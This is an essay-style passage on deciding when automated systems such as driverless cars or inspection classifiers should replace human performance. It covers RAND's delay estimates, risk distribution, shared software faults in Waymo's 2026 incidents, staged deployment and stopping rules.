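The best-known estimate of the harm from delay is *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research institute. They compared a policy of allowing automated vehicles once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. In most of the 500 futures they examined, the early start saved more lives in the short term. Waiting never reduced deaths in the long term, and its effect ranged from almost no difference to more than half a million additional deaths.

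RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures:

| | Early start | Late start |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with the average driver | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The initial 10% improvement accounts for very little of the difference. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If automated vehicles drove 5% of the miles and were 10% safer than human drivers, they would prevent about 185 deaths a year. If they drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer, they would prevent about 27,000. The early start saves more lives mainly because the vehicles begin to spread 20 years sooner and are assumed to be about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. The report's general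 findings follow the same pattern, with thousands of lives saved over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

All 500 futures come from one model, so they are not separate pieces of evidence. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (2017), the model's documentation, explains that the user supplies the growth in traffic, the spread of automated vehicles, their effect on how much people travel, and the safety of both kinds of vehicle over time. The model calculates the deaths that would follow from those assumptions but does not predict whether the assumptions will come true.

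The most important assumption is that wide use makes the vehicles safer. Kalra and Groves thought rapid improvement was implausible without widespread deployment, but Waymo's record gives some reason to doubt this. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271 million miles, about one mile for every 12,000 that Americans drive in a year. Waymo was reporting 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, which is more than RAND's 75% threshold. Waiting for a large improvement may therefore cause fewer deaths than Kalra and Groves estimated. But Waymo learned partly from carrying passengers, its figures come from a few cities, and nobody knows yet whether its cars reduce deaths by as much.

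Kalra did not conclude that a 10% improvement is always enough. She told RAND's writer that the right answer was probably somewhere between just better than average and nearly perfect, and that a backlash after one crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. RAND disclosed that her husband was president of a company developing automated vehicles and stated that he had no influence on the report.

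### Who carries the remaining risk?

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, accept that automated vehicles should do no more harm overall than human drivers, but deny that this is enough. One of their objections is that total harm can fall while risk shifts from one group to another. They quote another researcher's example in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. Total deaths fall by 900, but the additional pedestrians are killed by vehicles that may not have benefited them.

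The best reply is that there is no particular reason to think the existing distribution of risk is fair. Cars already kill pedestrians who gain nothing from the journey. Refusing the new vehicles would save 100 pedestrians but let 1,000 more occupants die, and that choice would need justifying too.

This reply works only if those are the only two options. Often the developer can improve how the vehicle detects pedestrians, and a good overall total does not justify leaving out an affordable improvement. If the improvement would take a year, the regulator has to weigh 900 lives against a year of extra risk to pedestrians, and might first allow the vehicles on roads with few pedestrians.

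A European Commission ethics report recommended in 2020 that no category of road user should face a greater risk than before. That rule becomes hard to apply if analysts keep dividing people into smaller groups. If each of 20 groups has an independent 5% chance of a false warning, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear worse off even when no group's risk has changed. It would be better to name the groups before deployment, giving priority to people who gain little and cannot easily avoid the danger, such as pedestrians and road workers for vehicles, or people who live beside the pipe for pipeline welds.

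Risk can also shift between present and future people. A developer might argue that extra deaths today are acceptable because they will lead to a much safer technology later. Koopman and Widen call this ethically controversial, since the people who die are not the ones who benefit, and the benefit may never come. The early policy that Kalra and Groves examined is easier to defend because it requires vehicles to be safer than the average driver from the start.

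### Average drivers and competent ones

In the earlier invented example, an automated vehicle had 8 deaths per billion miles, fewer than the human average of 10 but more than the 6.3 caused by drivers who were not drunk, exhausted or reckless. A careful driver who switched to the vehicle would face about 27% more risk.

However, the effect on total deaths depends on whose driving the automated vehicles replace. The drunk, exhausted and reckless drivers in that example caused 80 deaths per billion miles. Total deaths fall if these drivers would have driven at least 2.3% of the miles that the automated vehicles take over. They drive 5% of all miles, and people who have been drinking may be especially likely to take a driverless taxi. Requiring automated vehicles to match the competent driver's rate before they are allowed on the road would then leave some of the most dangerous drivers driving.

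Koopman and Widen also object to particular mistakes, even if the overall rate of harm is low. They imagine a fleet that reduces pedestrian deaths by 90%, but where every remaining death happens because a vehicle rolls through a stop sign. They point out that courts do not excuse a negligent driver for having a good record.

Comparing a replacement's total harm with that of average existing performance shows whether it would save lives. The competent person's standard helps identify errors that the developer should correct, such as running red lights, even when the replacement causes less harm overall. For weld inspection, that standard might be a rested inspector who follows the procedure. An employer can bring inspectors closer to it by changing their shifts, but improving a whole nation's drivers is much harder.

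### The same fault in every vehicle

Vehicles that run the same software can all have the same fault, whereas one human driver's mistake does not make all other drivers more likely to make it. Waymo had two problems with shared faults in 2026.

The first involved floods. On 20 April an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all had the defect, according to FOX Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. On the day of the incident, Waymo had already restricted where all of the affected cars could drive, to make them less likely to meet a flooded high-speed road. But a month later, Waymo cars ran into floodwater in Atlanta. Waymo stopped service there and in San Antonio, Houston and Dallas because of the weather, according to SFist's *Waymo Temporarily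 Suspends Freeway Service After Weird Construction Zone Incident Goes Viral* (2026).

The other problem was with construction zones on freeways. In May a passenger in the San Francisco area posted that his Waymo had driven through cones and past construction trucks at high speed. Waymo paused freeway rides in four markets that week while it updated its software, but did not say which incident had prompted the pause, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026).

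Waymo later resumed freeway service. On 5 November three of its driverless cars drove into a construction zone, and the next day another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the repeated incursions an imminent hazard. The department also said that similar incidents had occurred on 18 May, which supports the passenger's account that something went wrong that week. Waymo suspended freeway rides in all its markets and said that the recent construction-zone incidents had involved no injuries or collisions.

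A rare fault of this kind can make an accident record misleading. Suppose human drivers would cause 10 deaths a year in a certain amount of driving. A fleet doing the same driving causes 5, but each year there is also a 1% chance of a faulty update that kills 200 people before anyone can withdraw it. The fleet is still safer, with 7 expected deaths a year, but there is about a 90% chance that no such update occurs in the first ten years, and the record would then show only 5 deaths a year. If the faulty update would kill 600 people, the fleet would be more dangerous than human drivers, with 11 expected deaths a year, but its ten-year record would probably still show half as many deaths as theirs.

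A developer can reply that shared software also allows a shared correction. Waymo restricted thousands of cars on the day of the flood incident, whereas nobody can change the habits of thousands of drivers in a day. But the later events in Atlanta and California are a warning against relying on the first correction. A developer can limit the damage by sending each update to a small part of the fleet first. An operator also needs an alternative during a suspension. Waymo's passengers could take another taxi, but a company that had dismissed its weld inspectors would have nobody to read its radiographs.

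### Is there a better option than the replacement?

Existing practice can be so poor that beating it proves little. It can also be cheap to improve. American road deaths fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1976 to 1.20 in 2024, according to Scanlon and colleagues. Nearly all of that 64% fall, about 2.1% a year, came without driverless cars. At that pace, an automated vehicle that is 10% safer than today's average driver is only about five years ahead of ordinary progress. *The Road to Zero*, another RAND report, describes how American roads could look in 2050, with widespread driverless vehicles but also automatic braking in nearly all vehicles, road designs that slow traffic in dangerous places, and better care for people with severe injuries.

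A replacement can also get credit for an improvement that came from something else. In a hypothetical example from Koopman and Widen, a fleet of automated vehicles has 10% fewer deaths than existing traffic, but only because every vehicle has automatic emergency braking. Human-driven vehicles with the same brakes would be safer still. Koopman and Widen cite a study of a driver-supervised feature in which the adjusted crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off. A company could make the same mistake in weld inspection if it introduced a classifier and a better X-ray machine together. A fair test would compare the classifier with a human inspector who also uses the new machine.

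However, an alternative saves lives only if somebody adopts it. If a highway agency has no money to rebuild its junctions, refusing driverless cars will not get the junctions rebuilt. The decision maker should ask who would pay for the alternative and when it would be ready, then compare the realistic options, including adopting both the model and the alternative.

### How large a margin should uncertainty require?

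Someone who accepts that lower risk is a good reason to adopt a model can still want a margin of safety, because the risk estimate may be wrong. The size of the margin should depend on how easily the operator can reverse the decision to adopt it.

Suppose the existing method causes 10 deaths a year. Engineers think there is a 70% chance that a learned model would cause 6 and a 30% chance that it would cause 14. Its expected figure is 8.4, so adopting it would save 1.6 lives a year on average. Suppose also that one year of trials or use would show which figure is right. The results over ten years are then:

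| Policy | Expected lives saved | Extra deaths if the model is the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere, permanently | 16.0 | 40 |
| Hold a trial for a year without using the model, then decide | 25.2 | 0 |
| Use at a tenth of sites for a year, then decide | 25.4 | 0.4 |
| Use everywhere for a year, then decide | 26.8 | 4 |

Permanent adoption does worst by a wide margin, because it leaves a 30% chance of an error that nobody corrects. The other three policies differ by less than two lives. Using the model everywhere for a year has the best expected result, but a regulator could reasonably accept 1.4 more expected deaths to avoid a 30% chance of four extra deaths.

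A regulator who required 95% confidence that the model is safer would refuse it, since the confidence here is only 70%. For as long as the refusal lasted, there would be 1.6 more expected deaths a year than with the model in use. Refusal is justified if the trial is likely to settle the question. It is harder to justify if the regulator is waiting for evidence that testing cannot provide. For deaths on the road, Kalra and Paddock found that test driving alone could not provide that evidence before release.

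Requiring a large margin over existing practice makes more sense when a decision is hard to reverse or its faults stay hidden. If engineers design bridges with a formula that overestimates their strength, the bridges may stand for decades before an extreme load reveals the error, and strengthening them all would be very expensive. The case for a large margin is weaker for a driverless taxi service, because the operator can suspend it quickly and most serious crashes are noticed immediately.

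### Who answers for the harm?

Koopman and Widen imagine a self-driving car that runs a red light and kills a pedestrian while its passenger naps, as the manufacturer had invited them to do. The police arrest the passenger. A human driver who ran the light would probably be negligent, but the law is unsettled on how to treat a computer that does the same. The law could be similarly unclear in weld inspection if a classifier clears a batch of radiographs, an inspector signs the report, and one of the welds then fails.

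They propose holding the computer driver to the standard of a human driver and making the manufacturer responsible when it falls short. This would tell victims whom to pursue and give the manufacturer a reason to correct faults. Unclear responsibility is a problem, but legislators can settle it before launch and it does not change how many people die, so it seems a better reason to fix the law than to reject a safer system.

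Legal blame is also a poor measure of safety. If other cars rear-ended robotaxis twice as often as they rear-ended human-driven cars, the robotaxi company might never be at fault, but its vehicles would still be contributing to crashes. Koopman and Widen therefore want both at-fault and total crashes to be lower than for human drivers.

### How much safer do people want automated systems to be?

In surveys, people usually ask for more than a small improvement. Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, questioned 499 people with a between-subject design, which means that different groups answered different versions of the survey. The respondents said whether they would accept various levels of traffic risk, and the researchers fitted curves to show how acceptance fell as the risk rose. As Koopman and Widen summarise the result, people might tolerate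 vehicles that are four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broad acceptance would take an improvement of about a hundred times. The researchers themselves called their single survey "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*

*Self-driving vehicles against human drivers* reports four further studies in China and South Korea. In two of them, participants again wanted self-driving vehicles to be four to five times as safe as human drivers. In the other two, the researchers presented self-driving and human-driven vehicles as equally safe, but participants still accepted less risk from the self-driving ones. Lower trust explained this better than stronger negative feelings did.

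*Safer than the average human* found that most drivers rate themselves as better than average. Most also wanted self-driving cars to be safer than their own driving before they would ride in one, buy one or allow them on public roads. Some of these drivers must be overconfident, but most drivers can be safer than average if a few very dangerous ones raise the average risk.

Being four to five times as safe means causing 75% to 80% less harm, so these respondents were asking for roughly the stricter policy that Kalra and Groves thought could lead to many more deaths. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes, which would make its cars about five and a half times as safe. The IIHS figure of 68% fewer police-reportable crashes would make them about three times as safe.

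Surveys measure what people accept, which is different from what is justified. Respondents might answer differently if they had to choose between a safer car now and several more years of ordinary road deaths. Public attitudes still matter, because a backlash could close a service that saves lives, and because pedestrians who never chose to share a road with driverless cars have a claim to be heard. But none of this makes four or five the correct number. If distrust is the main reason for the demand, independent crash data might satisfy people more than a further improvement that they don't believe is real.

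### Starting small, with rules for stopping

The staged deployment described earlier starts small enough that a bad model does little damage. The first stage must also be large enough to reveal a bad model, and the operator should expand the deployment only if the results meet conditions fixed in advance.

The railway with 200 level crossings could begin by installing learned models at 20 of them, where they would work for 100,000 hours a year in total. If its attendants miss 50 obstructions per million hours, they would miss 5 a year on average at those crossings. The railway would stop if the models reached 10 misses at any point in the year. Otherwise, it would expand to 100 crossings for another year, where attendants would miss 25 on average, and stop if the models reached 35.

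| True miss rate of the models | Chance of stopping in the first stage | Chance of stopping in the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Same as attendants | 3% | 3% |
| Twice as high | 54% | 99% |
| Three times as high | 93% | Almost certain |

The first stage catches only very bad models, but it can't do much harm. Attendants' errors cause 0.20 deaths a year across the network, so even models three times as dangerous would add only about 0.04 expected deaths at 20 crossings.

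These rules detect a high overall rate, but they are slow to respond to a specific fault. The railway therefore needs another rule for an event that reveals an error all the cameras would repeat, such as failing to detect a person in a wheelchair. One such event is weak evidence of the overall miss rate, but if engineers can reproduce it, they have good evidence about every crossing. This qualifies Adkins's warning about viral videos, because a video of one crash can be strong evidence of a fault in a whole fleet even though it is weak evidence that driverless cars are dangerous in general.

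The stages also need to add new conditions gradually, such as snow, floods or freeways, where speeds are higher and construction zones differ from those on city streets.

### When should the evidence reverse a decision?

Stopping is not always the safe choice, because it brings back the existing method. Let *p* be the probability that a suspected fault is real, *H* the extra harm from continuing if it is, and *B* the harm that continued use prevents if it is not. The operator should stop when

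*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

If a model would prevent 4 deaths a year when sound but cause 20 extra deaths a year when faulty, the operator should stop using it once the probability of a fault exceeds one in six, without waiting for proof. If the fault would cause only one extra death a year, the operator should keep using the model until that probability exceeds four in five, while working on a correction.

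A narrower suspension lowers *B*, so it is reasonable to act on weaker evidence. California's ban applied only to freeways and left Waymo's street service running, which provides nearly all the evidence of its safety. No one had been hurt when the state acted, but there had been incidents in May and November, and road workers were at risk. The state will lift the ban when Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. On the facts reported so far, this looks like a sound use of a stopping rule, although the department has not published an estimate of the risk.

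Evidence other than accidents can also justify reversing an adoption, such as evidence that inspectors have lost the skill to take over, that one group is bearing much more of the harm than expected, or that a cheaper and safer alternative has become available. The system should also return to an earlier stage when its software is updated or it is used in a new place, unless engineers can show that the old results still apply.

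A refusal also needs conditions under which it would be reversed. A regulator who turns down a model could name the result that would change the decision and set a date to review it. That result might come from another operator's service record, or from a blind trial showing that the existing inspectors miss more defects than previously assumed.
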